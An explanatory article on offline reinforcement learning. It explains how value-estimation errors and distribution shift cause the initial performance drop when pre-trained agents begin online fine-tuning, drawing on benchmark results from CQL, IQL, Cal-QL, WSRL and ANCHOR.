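# From offline data to online deployment: distribution shift, the initial drop in fine-tuning, and generalisation to changed environments

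## What changes when an agent trained on recorded data starts to act?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. Usually the agent learns by acting and adjusting its behaviour according to the reward it receives. In offline RL, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the logs of an older controller or demonstrations by a human operator. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, saw this as a way to turn large datasets into decision-making systems for fields such as healthcare, education and robotics, where an untrained agent often cannot be allowed to experiment.

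Once an agent is deployed, its own actions help determine which situations it encounters, and some of those situations will be missing from the recorded data. Many agents also keep training after deployment on experience they collect themselves. Researchers call this online fine-tuning, and performance often falls before it rises.

### States, actions and values

At each moment the environment is in some state, s. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities. The agent chooses an action, a, such as torques on the joints. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and returns a reward, r. The tuple (s, a, r, s′) is one transition, and an offline dataset is a list of transitions, often around a million. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

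An agent chooses actions using its policy, π, which gives either a single action or a probability distribution over actions for each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, called the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

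A value function, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In the algorithms most relevant here, one neural network represents the policy (the "actor") and another estimates Q (the "critic"). Training pushes the actor towards actions to which the critic gives high values, so the quality of the policy depends on the accuracy of the critic.

### An estimate built on an estimate

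One could estimate Q(s, a) by waiting for the episode to end and adding up the rewards. Most offline RL algorithms do something quicker. They take one recorded transition and move Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in the next state. This is the temporal-difference target. The reward r is a fact from the dataset, but Q(s′, a′) is itself an estimate, from the same network that is in training. Updating one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping.

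Bootstrapping works as long as real observations keep coming in, even though learning estimates from other estimates sounds circular. If the only reward lies at the end of a maze, the agent first learns the value of the last step before the goal, then the step before that, and so on back through the maze. Bootstrapping also lets an agent combine recordings. From one recording that goes from A to B and another that goes from B to C, it can learn a route from A to C that nobody recorded. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this stitching.

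The problem is a′, which comes from the current policy, while the next state s′ comes from the dataset. The policy may choose an action that was never recorded in that state. The critic has not been trained on that action there, but it still outputs a value because a neural network produces an output for any input.

Suppose the best available action in s′ is worth 10, but the critic gives 15 to an action nobody tried. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the preceding step becomes 14.85 instead of 9.9. The error carries back through earlier steps, and fifty steps earlier an overestimate of 5 is still about 3. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, because training pushes the policy towards whichever action has the highest Q, which favours overestimated actions over underestimated ones.

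An agent that learns online can correct this error by trying the overrated action, getting a poor reward, and lowering its estimate of the action's value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies the loss of that correction as the central difficulty of the offline setting. The result can be worse than a mediocre policy. Fu and colleagues note that a standard algorithm, run on recordings from an expert, can produce Q-values that diverge. Expert data are normally considered good data, but they show very little of what happens after a wrong action.

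### Two forms of restraint, and plain imitation

Offline algorithms therefore need a way to discourage actions outside the dataset. They usually either lower the estimated values of such actions or keep the policy close to the recorded ones.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, does the former. It trains the critic to minimise

α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions] + ½ × [average squared distance from Q(s, a) to its target]

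The second bracket is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The first is the pessimism. It pushes down the values of actions the policy likes and pushes up the values of actions in the recordings, so an action that is popular with the policy and rare in the data loses value, while a policy that already matches the data incurs no net penalty. The constant α sets the strength. (In practice the algorithm takes the average over the actions that currently have high Q-values, which is roughly where the policy is heading.)

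Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of the policy's value in a state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so individual actions can still be overestimated, particularly those common in the data. The required α shrinks as the dataset grows, because more evidence reduces the need for caution.

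TD3+BC leaves the critic's training alone and restrains the actor. TD3 is an established online algorithm, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to imitate the actions in a dataset. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed one line of TD3 so that the policy maximises the average, over the dataset, of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

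The left-hand term rewards actions the critic rates highly, and the right-hand term penalises distance from the recorded action a. The size of Q depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks, so Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q. The only other step in their method is rescaling the state features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the method to teach the basic offline trade-off, and points out that TD3 has its own precaution of keeping two critics and using the lower estimate.

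Behaviour cloning on its own needs no critic or rewards, so it avoids bootstrapping errors, but its performance depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. Fujimoto and Gu compared it with CQL and TD3+BC on D4RL's normalised scale, where 0 is an agent acting at random and 100 is an expert. On recordings from a half-trained one-legged hopping robot, cloning scored 30, CQL 44 and TD3+BC 99.5. On expert recordings of a running robot called HalfCheetah, cloning scored 105 and TD3+BC 106, so the critic made almost no difference. Over all fifteen datasets, the totals were 595 for cloning, 764 for CQL and 979 for TD3+BC. These results slightly understate CQL's performance, because its released code scores below its originally published results. TD3+BC also trained faster, taking 39 minutes compared with four hours and eleven minutes for CQL.

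Removing the cloning term from TD3+BC ruined its performance on nearly every dataset except some of those recorded from random behaviour, so the method depends on this restraint. The restraint also has a drawback, which is the focus of the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026). If offline training leaves an action with almost no probability, the agent will seldom try it later, even where trying it would show that it is the better choice. This may be acceptable for an agent that stays frozen after training, but it puts an agent that is supposed to improve at a disadvantage from the start.

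### Missing states and changed environments

Both forms of restraint apply only to actions in states that the dataset contains, a limit that Kumar and colleagues state explicitly. During training, every s and s′ comes from the recordings, so the critic never has to evaluate an unfamiliar state. The agent first encounters unfamiliar states at deployment.

In a state missing from the recorded data, TD3+BC has no recorded action to stay close to and CQL has applied no penalty, so the policy's behaviour depends on how its network extrapolates. Fujimoto and Gu found that policies trained online performed similarly from one episode to the next, while every offline method they tested, including their own, had some episodes far worse than its average. They suspected that unfamiliar states were the cause but did not test this, and they left the problem unsolved.

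Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those the agent later encounters. The term covers two situations that need different remedies, and Ni and colleagues are right to distinguish them.

Suppose a four-legged robot trained on recordings from a maze clips a corner on its first run and ends up wedged against a wall, at an angle that appears nowhere in the data. The maze has not changed, and the recordings are accurate, but they don't cover this position. More recordings from the same maze would help if they included some clumsy runs, and so would letting the robot practise.

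If someone moves a wall in the maze, the recorded data become out of date. The robot may stand in a familiar spot, facing a corridor that was open in a thousand recordings but is now closed. Its value function can be accurate for the old maze and wrong for this one, and training on another million transitions from the old maze would only reinforce the error. The same problem arises if friction, the weight of a limb or the reward changes. A change in appearance is slightly different, because the old behaviour may still be right if the agent can recognise where it is.

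A real deployment can suffer from both problems at once, as when the moved wall sends the robot down corridors it has never seen. But an experiment in an unchanged simulator does not test how an agent copes with changed conditions, even if the agent reaches unfamiliar states, and good performance under new conditions does not prove that the original dataset was complete.

### How small errors compound

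An agent usually drifts into situations unlike its training data gradually. A small error takes it somewhere slightly unusual, where its next choice is slightly worse.

Even without that feedback, a small error rate makes an error likely over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at every step, independent of the other steps, its chance of finishing without an error is about 61% for a 50-step episode and 13% for a 200-step episode (0.99²⁰⁰). Whether this matters depends on the consequences of an error. A walking robot may recover from a badly placed foot within a step or two, but if it falls over, it earns no more reward for the rest of the episode.

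Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much reward an agent that imitates an expert can lose this way. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step earns at most one point. The probability that it has made at least one error by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, a single error loses every later point, so the expected loss at step t is at most tε. Over an episode of H steps, these losses add up to at most roughly εH²/2.

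The loss can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows a loss of 20 points out of 200 in a 200-step episode, and 80 out of 400 in a 400-step episode. If each error lost only one point, the losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 points. Most tasks will stay well under the quadratic bound, but some reach it, including a three-state example from Ross and Bagnell.

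Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that people had for years drawn too broad a conclusion against behaviour cloning from this result. One error can still wreck an episode, but the expected loss also depends on how quickly errors become rarer as the number of recorded episodes, n, increases. In the older analysis, the per-step error rate falls in proportion to 1/n, which leaves an expected loss proportional to H²/n for episodes of H steps. Foster and colleagues studied imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving low probability to the expert's action and which most practitioners already use. They proved that the chance of any disagreement with the expert during a whole episode then falls in proportion to 1/n. Since one episode is worth at most H points, the expected loss grows only as H/n.

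Their proof relies on the fact that the imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever is in control, so the switch from the expert's states to the imitator's own, which was supposed to cause the problem, adds no further error.

The result requires a deterministic expert, which always chooses the same action in the same state, and an imitator with shared parameters, meaning one network for all time steps. The policies that network can represent must also include the expert's, an assumption known as realisability. Without parameter sharing, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random, even when the other conditions hold. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider, using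 trained RL agents as the experts. After adjusting the rewards for episode length, they found that the imitator's shortfall stayed flat as episodes got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

Much of the data in offline RL does not meet these conditions. Human demonstrators vary from one attempt to the next, and Fu and colleagues warn that human behaviour may not match any policy the network can represent. The theorem also concerns pure imitation, whereas an offline RL agent is designed to depart from its data where its critic rates other actions more highly. Compounding error is therefore a real risk for these agents, but it does not always grow as H². Its size depends on the expert, the network and, above all, whether the task allows the agent to recover from mistakes.

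### The test suites

Most of the evidence about offline training and fine-tuning comes from a few public benchmarks, nearly all of them simulated. Fu and colleagues defend simulation on the grounds that a policy has to be run to be evaluated, and a simulator lets every laboratory do this under the same conditions. Four families of tasks from their collection, D4RL, appear often in the literature. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) uses all four to study fine-tuning, and *AdamO* (2026) still treats them as standard.

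- The locomotion tasks ask simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) to move forward, with recordings that range from random behaviour through a half-trained "medium" policy to an even mixture of medium and expert runs.
- AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze with a reward only at the goal, and in most versions the recordings show journeys between other places, so the agent has to stitch a route together.
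- Kitchen asks a robot arm to complete four jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, from human demonstrations that contain the whole sequence in order ("complete"), the whole sequence in only some of the recordings ("partial") or just fragments of it ("mixed").
- Adroit gives a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom a pen to turn, a door to open, a nail to hammer or a ball to move, and its smallest datasets hold only 25 human demonstrations per task.

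The names of the Kitchen and locomotion datasets are easy to misread, because a "better" dataset means something different in each group. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) points out that the Kitchen datasets differ in how much of the task they cover, while the locomotion datasets differ in how far along in training the recording policy was.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a newer and harder benchmark, with 85 datasets covering maze navigation, object manipulation and drawing. The datasets deliberately vary the type of data. For the same maze, they may contain long purposeful journeys, short pieces that the agent has to join, or noisy wandering that covers a lot of ground but demonstrates nothing well. The benchmark was designed for agents that can reach any goal on request, but it also includes versions with one fixed goal and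 an ordinary reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses those versions throughout.

In their standard form, D4RL and OGBench test an agent in the environment that produced its data, whereas Procgen tests it on levels it has never seen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It consists of sixteen video games in which a program generates levels with new layouts and artwork, so an agent can train on a fixed set of levels, typically 500, and be tested on others.

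## How large is the initial drop, and does it always happen?

The initial drop can wipe out everything an agent has learned from its recordings. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* shows this on the "partial" version of the Kitchen task, with agents pre-trained using three algorithms: CQL, Cal-QL (a variant of CQL for fine-tuning), and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on recorded actions. The recordings were then discarded, and the agents learned from their own experience. The CQL and IQL agents fell almost at once to a success rate near zero and stayed down. The Cal-QL agent also fell, then recovered, but struggled to exceed its level before the drop. When the recordings stayed in the training mix, all three algorithms fine-tuned normally.

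The paper uses "unlearning" for a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover with more training, and "forgetting" for the loss of pre-training to the point where recovery is nearly impossible. All three agents unlearned, but only CQL and IQL forgot.

Whether a drop appears temporary or lasting can depend on how long fine-tuning runs. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL made agents worse in most locomotion tasks. But when the Hopper run was extended to a million steps, performance fell drastically, then recovered and ended above its starting point.

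The same algorithm can also give different results in different studies. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, also fine-tuned CQL on kitchen-partial without the recordings, with somewhat different settings. Their agent's success rate fell from 70% to zero but was back up to 44% after 400,000 steps. PORL, which keeps the pre-trained policy and trains a new critic, also fell from 70% to zero but finished at 91%.

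### Measuring the drop

Cho and colleagues define catastrophic failure as the success rate at the start of fine-tuning minus the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 online steps. They also measure the average success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps.

A hypothetical robot opens a door in 70% of attempts when fine-tuning begins. Its success rate falls to 5% by step 20,000, then rises to 40% by step 60,000 and 75% by step 100,000, and stays at 98% from step 300,000 onwards. The 65-point drop does not matter to someone who only wants the finished policy, but it does matter to someone who has to use the door early in fine-tuning. An agent that never changed its policy would have no drop, but its final success rate would still be 70%.

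Cho and colleagues compared six methods on six tasks from AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit, with five runs per task. They used no offline data during fine-tuning. Besides the methods above, they tested WSRL, which first collects a few thousand steps with the frozen policy, and their own method, ANCHOR, which at first keeps the policy close to its pre-trained version. The averages over the six tasks were as follows.

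| Method | Success at the start (%) | Drop in the first 100,000 steps (points) | Success at step 400,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 41.3 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| Cal-QL | 44.3 | 34.5 | 69.2 |
| IQL | 27.8 | 23.7 | 18.5 |
| PORL | 48.8 | 47.3 | 79.2 |
| WSRL | 45.0 | 36.7 | 84.2 |
| ANCHOR | 45.7 | 11.7 | 95.7 |

Every method except ANCHOR lost more than three-quarters of its starting success. IQL has the second-smallest drop in the table, but mainly because its starting success was lower. On one of the AntMaze tasks it started at zero, so it could not fall. Cho and colleagues warn that a small drop has to be read together with the starting level.

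ANCHOR's lead is large, but the comparison somewhat favours it. ANCHOR uses settings chosen separately for each task, while most of the other methods kept settings from existing code. The 100,000-step window also makes ANCHOR's drop look smaller. On kitchen-mixed, the drop is 3 points within the window but 22 points over the whole run. The restraint on ANCHOR's policy takes 160,000 steps to fade out in that task, so the window ends before the agent is fully free to change.

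*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) instead uses a relative measure, which is the worst return during fine-tuning minus the initial return, divided by the initial return. The imaginary door-opener's fall from 70% to 5% would count as −93%. This corrects for different starting levels. By the averages in the table, IQL lost 85% of its initial success and WSRL 82%, so they no longer look very different. But the relative measure is not much use for an agent that starts near zero, since a fall from 2% to zero counts as a 100% loss.

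Both measures also rely on a minimum, which makes them sensitive to noise. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 70%, and the experimenter tests it ten times with 20 attempts each. By luck alone, the worst of the ten tests will come out at about 54% on average, an apparent drop of 16 points. Noise like this cannot explain a fall from 70% to zero, but it could explain small differences between methods.

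### How long recovery takes

Neither measure records how long the agent's performance stays below its starting level. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for its own method, HiP3, which pre-trains a pool of policies with different degrees of pessimism and then chooses among them as it goes along. The paper defines recovery as the first checkpoint after the drop at which the agent is back at its starting level. The 24 runs covered two simulated bodies, two datasets for each body, and both unchanged and changed versions of the task, with three runs per combination.

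All 24 runs recovered. The median run took 12,000 online steps, 18 runs recovered within 20,000, and the slowest took 38,000. HalfCheetah typically needed 7,000 to 11,000 steps, while Hopper needed 17,000 to 26,000.

These encouraging results used datasets from random behaviour and from the early part of another agent's training. The starting levels were therefore modest, which made them easier to regain than an expert level. An agent also counts as recovered if it reaches its old level once and then falls again. The result covers only one method on two bodies, so it doesn't show that agents in general recover within 38,000 steps.

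The same study compared drops on the original tasks with drops on changed versions of them. The researchers raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increased friction by a fifth, added noise, and altered the reward to credit forward movement less and penalise effort more. HiP3's average drop was 7.9 on the original tasks and 12.7 on the changed ones. Cal-QL's drops were 3.4 and 13.4, and those for a combination of two established methods that learn a model of the environment were 9.5 and 16.3. The study calls these relative drops but doesn't state a unit, so they are best compared only with one another.

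The drop was larger on the changed task than on the original in 11 of the 12 pairings of method and dataset. The exception was Cal-QL on Hopper's random data, where the drop was 3.4 on the changed task and 4.2 on the original. A changed environment therefore seems to make the drop worse, but the drop also occurs when the environment stays the same. HiP3 had the best average final score on the original tasks, but not the smallest average drop. Its developers list the initial drop among its limitations.

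### Whether every agent drops

Wang, White and White tested three methods meant to protect the pre-trained policy. They started from near-optimal policies trained on expert recordings from D4RL's locomotion tasks, and averaged each result over 15 runs. One method kept a frozen copy of the old policy beside the new one, another penalised changes to the policy, and the third used ten pessimistic critics before switching to an ordinary online algorithm. With each method, performance degraded in at least one of the two environments tested.

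The researchers then varied the quality of the starting policy and fine-tuned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm that encourages varied actions. In HalfCheetah, better starting policies had larger drops. In the other two environments, every agent dropped to near-random performance, however well it started. Part of the link between a good start and a large drop is therefore arithmetic, because when all agents fall to about the same level, the one that started highest loses the most. All the agents eventually outperformed SAC trained from scratch, so the pre-training still helped.

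Three offline algorithms that kept their cautious training rules during fine-tuning largely avoided the drop, though IQL did so less successfully than the other two. However, they learned slowly, and in a couple of environments SAC finished far ahead of them. Across their experiments, Wang, White and White found that many algorithms either degrade or barely improve. Their own method tries to avoid both problems by gradually shifting control from the old policy to the new one.

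Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, seem to contradict this. They say that large drops are infrequent because existing fine-tuning algorithms already protect against distribution shift. They then show an exception, the AntMaze dataset on which IQL had its largest drop. IQL's score kept declining throughout fine-tuning and finished at 37.8. Their method, which varies the strength of the restraint from state to state, dropped about as far at first but recovered quickly and finished at 70.8.

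The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Yang and colleagues were mainly discussing algorithms that restrain the policy during fine-tuning, and their agents also kept training on the offline dataset. Both practices tend to reduce the drop. Cho and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the offline data directly, by fine-tuning CQL with and without it. Removing the data often caused a sharp early fall in performance, except on the door task, where the agent had little success to lose.

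Still, drops are probably more common than "infrequent" suggests, even for restrained algorithms. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* found that IQL, one of the algorithms Wang, Yang and colleagues had in mind, lost performance in most of the locomotion tasks, contrary to earlier reports.

Some agents do not drop at all. In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026), an agent pre-trained for a million steps on object-manipulation tasks from OGBench kept its performance when it switched to online learning and began improving immediately. This result is averaged over five tasks, with three runs per task. *SMAC* (2026) makes the absence of a drop one of its criteria for a good pre-training method. It also reports that a larger dataset does not always prevent a drop. In two environments, agents quickly unlearned even when the dataset was big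 enough to learn an optimal policy from.

The drop is common but not inevitable. It tends to be worst when the starting policy is good, the offline data is no longer available, and the algorithm can change the policy quickly.

### What averages and final scores hide

Most papers report a learning curve averaged over several runs with different random seeds, which can understate the drop in each run. Suppose five agents each succeed 70% of the time, except at one checkpoint, different for each agent, where the success rate falls to zero. At each of these checkpoints, four agents are at 70% and one is at zero, so the average is 56%. The averaged curve shows a dip of only 14 points, even though every agent failed completely at some point. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the drop in each run before averaging.

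An average success rate can also differ from every individual agent's rate. On the door task, Cho and colleagues report a final success rate of 80% for WSRL, with a standard error of 20 points. With five runs, those figures can only mean that about four agents opened the door every time and one never did. Cal-QL's 19%, with a standard error of 19 points, is consistent with one agent succeeding about 95% of the time and four never succeeding. Someone who deploys a single robot will get one of these agents, and if it is one that fails, the average is a poor guide to how it will perform.

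Final scores don't show the initial drop. In a further test on an OGBench manipulation task, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned an agent with flow Q-learning, an algorithm that can represent more varied policies than most. The agent's success rate fell by 26 points within the first 100,000 steps but reached 100% by the end.

This hardly matters in a simulator, because a robot that falls over is upright again after the next reset. On a physical system making ten decisions per second, the 12,000 steps of a typical HiP3 recovery would take 20 minutes, and the slowest recovery would take just over an hour. A real hopping robot that fell after every 100 steps would fall 120 times in those 20 minutes, and it might break before its performance recovered.

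Wang, White and White give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling. The existing controls probably waste energy, but they keep the building comfortable, and an agent trained on their records would start out performing about as well. Lower energy bills later would not justify letting a ward get cold while the agent learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that a pre-trained policy must meet the safety requirements of an online system from the moment it starts collecting new data. The HiP3 paper suggests keeping the offline policy available as a fallback, or holding back aggressive updates early on.

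## How do errors in the value function cause the drop?

Most explanations of the initial drop begin with the critic. Once fine-tuning starts, the critic's updates also use transitions from the agent's own runs, and some of these lead to states missing from the offline data. The target r + γQ(s′, a′) then depends on a value estimate that was never fitted to data from that state. If the estimate is too high or too low, the update can shift the policy away from an action that was working.

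### One choice, two ways to get it wrong

Suppose an agent has to choose between a good action, A, and a mediocre one, B. A brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 8, so with γ = 0.99, A is worth 7.92. B is worth 5. The critic's estimates of both values are correct at first, and the policy picks A.

The state after A also offers an unfamiliar action that is worth 1, but the critic values it at 11. Because 11 is higher than 8, the policy moves towards this action, and the agent starts collecting 1 where it used to collect 8. The error also spreads backwards, raising A's target to 0.99 × 11 = 10.89. The critic now rates A almost 6 points above B, although B would be the better choice for an agent that follows A with the bad action, since A is then worth only 0.99.

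A pessimistic critic can produce the opposite error. This time the unfamiliar action after A is truly worth 8, but offline training has pushed its estimated value down to 2. The agent takes A, the policy proposes the unfamiliar action next, and A's target becomes 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. After enough updates, A's value has fallen from 7.92 to 1.98, and the policy switches to B, which is valued at 5, even though A was a good action and worked when the agent took it.

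Even accurate new data can do this kind of damage if they correct one value before another. Suppose the pessimistic critic values action A at 3 and action B at 1. Both values are far too low, but their order is right. When the agent tries B while exploring, the update correctly raises B's value to 5, and B now looks better than A. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) explain that CQL fails early in this way because the real return of a poor action looks like an improvement next to values that are much too low.

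In all these cases, the problem comes from the order of the values. If the critic had subtracted 6 from every value, A would be at 1.92 and B at −1, and the policy would still pick A. *OGPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies, also argues that an error that shifts all actions' values equally matters less than an error in their values relative to each other.

Online, the agent can also correct overestimates more easily than underestimates. Trying an overestimated action exposes the error, a process that Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call corrective feedback in *DisCor*. But if the agent underestimates A and its policy switches to B, it seldom takes A, so it collects little data that could raise A's estimated value again.

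But corrective feedback can fail, because each update relies on the estimated value of the next state, and if that estimate is wrong, repeating the action does not correct the error. Kumar, Gupta and Levine illustrate this with a small tree of states that gives rewards only at the ends of the branches. The agent passes the root in every episode but rarely reaches any one end, so the root keeps receiving updates based on values that the agent seldom corrects. In small test problems with known true values, the error at a state sometimes grew as the agent visited it more. They also proved that, in some problems, the number of rounds of updates needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. These agents learned from scratch, so the results do not directly concern the drop, but they suggest that an agent may not correct its overestimates in the first few episodes.

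### Evidence of overestimation

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) measured overestimation on halfcheetah-medium by comparing the critic's values for 1,000 state-action pairs with the returns the policy earned in simulation. The critic used to train the policy overestimated these returns. Critics trained separately on fresh data did not have the same bias, although their errors also grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. A policy trained against one critic learns to favour the actions that critic overrates.

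Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, gave an early diagnosis of the drop. They pre-trained an agent with CQL on halfcheetah-medium, then fine-tuned it with SAC, which has no pessimistic penalty. When they fine-tuned it on new experience alone, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

They also tried sampling at random from a single pool of old and new transitions. The agent avoided the early drop but improved slowly. The dataset holds a million transitions, so after 10,000 online steps only about 1% of the pool is new. This comparison shows that the choice of training data affects the drop, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside the agent.

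Lee and colleagues' next experiment came closer to that. They took a policy pre-trained with CQL and paired it with either CQL's own pessimistic critic or a critic trained with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). FQE estimates the value of a fixed policy from recordings by ordinary temporal-difference updates, without CQL's pessimistic penalty. They fine-tuned both pairs in the same way, with a sampling scheme that favours recorded transitions similar to the new ones.

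On the random dataset, the two critics did about equally well. On the medium-expert dataset, the agent with the ordinary critic lost its good policy, and its average return reached zero at one point. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the actions in each dataset. The random data covers a wide range of actions, including many bad ones, so even an ordinary critic is trained on them. The medium-expert data contains few bad actions, and the ordinary critic can badly overrate those it was not trained on.

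Each pair started with the same policy and went through the same fine-tuning, with only the critic changed, so the comparison shows that the choice of critic can determine whether the policy keeps its performance. It does not quite isolate the effect of pessimism, because the critics were also trained differently. CQL's critic learned alongside the policy, while the FQE critic started from random weights after the policy was finished and trained for 250,000 updates. It is also an inference that the ordinary critic failed through overestimation, since the comparison reports returns and not errors in the values.

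In a longer version of the test, with several critics per agent, the ordinary critics again led to an early drop in returns on the medium and medium-expert datasets. After a million steps, the two kinds of agent had similar returns on every dataset except the random one, where the pessimistic agents did clearly better. So on this simulated body, starting out pessimistic reduced the early drop without lowering later returns.

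Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a more specific test in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*. They also replaced the offline critic with one trained without pessimism, then continued training the policy with SAC or TD3. Performance fell sharply at the start and did not recover. When they capped the values of other actions relative to the value of the policy's most likely action, performance held up. Since the cap removes overestimates of the other actions and leaves the reference value unchanged, this is good evidence that overrated actions can ruin a policy.

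### The downward spiral

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* reported the earlier Kitchen results, in which the performance of CQL and IQL agents fell to near zero once they lost access to the offline data. To find out what that data contributed, the researchers fine-tuned Cal-QL on kitchen-partial, drawing 0, 5, 10 or 25% of each training batch from it. The usual share for Kitchen is 25%, and performance got worse when they reduced it.

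The researchers also tracked the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between Q(s, a) and its target. On the agent's new transitions, this error stayed small whatever the share of offline data. On the offline data, the error grew as that share shrank, and the average Q-value also diverged. The critic lost its fit to the offline data as it adapted to the new transitions. CQL and IQL showed the same pattern more severely.

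The small error on new data shows only that the critic's values agree with one another, not that they are correct. In the underestimation example, the critic ends up valuing A at 1.98 and the next action at 2. The target for A is also 1.98, so the error is zero even though A's value is 5.94 too low.

At the start of fine-tuning, the Q-values fell on the new data as well. This happened with CQL, Cal-QL and IQL across the three Kitchen datasets, and the WSRL paper calls it a "downward spiral". The paper's explanation is that the first few online runs lead to unfamiliar state-action pairs, which pessimistic training has given low values, and the updates pass these values back to the actions that came before.

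CQL and Cal-QL also keep their penalties during fine-tuning. With so little new experience to offset it, the penalty keeps lowering the values of untried actions. If it pushes the unfamiliar action in the example from 2 down to 1, A's target drops from 1.98 to 0.99, although the agent has learned nothing new about A. The policy changes before the critic recovers.

Other researchers have seen values jump upwards at the same moment. Nakamoto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place an object from camera images, with a reward only for success. CQL's values were far below the true ones at the end of offline training, then rose abruptly when fine-tuning began, while the success rate fell. Luo and colleagues describe a similar jump when ordinary online updates replace CQL's pessimistic ones.

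The difference probably comes from what the agent trains on after the switch to online training. Nakamoto and colleagues kept the offline data in the mix, and Luo's group describe what happens when the penalty is removed. The Kitchen experiments kept the penalty but dropped the offline data, so little stopped the values from falling. Whether values rise or fall, the change can harm the policy if some actions' values move before others.

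These results don't establish that errors in the value function cause the drop. The researchers controlled the share of offline data in the Kitchen experiment, so it shows that removing the recordings harms both the agent's performance and the critic's fit. But the same batches train the actor, so removing the recordings also ends the actor's training on the recorded states, and this could explain the poor performance instead of the critic's poor fit. The evidence on the jump in values is limited to timing, as Nakamoto and colleagues say only that the recovery in performance "coincides" with the adjustment of the Q-values.

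A falling Q-value is not always an error. In Kitchen, the agent loses one point per step for every unfinished task, so a policy that completes nothing earns −4 at each step. Once the policy has collapsed, even an accurate critic would give much lower values. Part of the downward spiral in Q-values could therefore reflect a real decline in the policy's performance.

IQL does not fit this explanation well. Its critic has no pessimistic penalty, and the WSRL paper describes IQL's values as "not conservative at all", yet they still spiral downwards. Pessimism cannot be the reason, which leaves poor extrapolation to new states or a policy that has got worse.

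The best support for the spiral comes from WSRL's warm-up phase, in which the frozen policy collects 5,000 steps of data before training resumes. On one AntMaze task, this kept the critic's values from plunging and its error on the offline data small. On two Kitchen tasks, a warm-up with random actions was hardly better than none. The early data therefore have to resemble the data the critic was trained on, as the explanation predicts, and filling the empty replay buffer is not enough.

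### Why pessimism works both ways

If pessimism had lowered the bad action's estimated value from 11 to 2 in the example, the policy would have stayed with the familiar action worth 8. But the same penalty lowers a good unfamiliar action's estimate from 8 to 2, which is how A lost its place to B. The critic has no data to distinguish the good unfamiliar action from the bad one, because the dataset contains neither.

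During offline training, wrongly lowering an action's value does little harm, because the same state usually has recorded actions with reasonable values. At worst, the agent misses an improvement. Online, the agent may reach a new state where every action is unfamiliar, so the training target for the previous action has to use a low value. The error then lowers the estimated value of the tested action that led to the new state, as well as keeping the agent away from untested actions.

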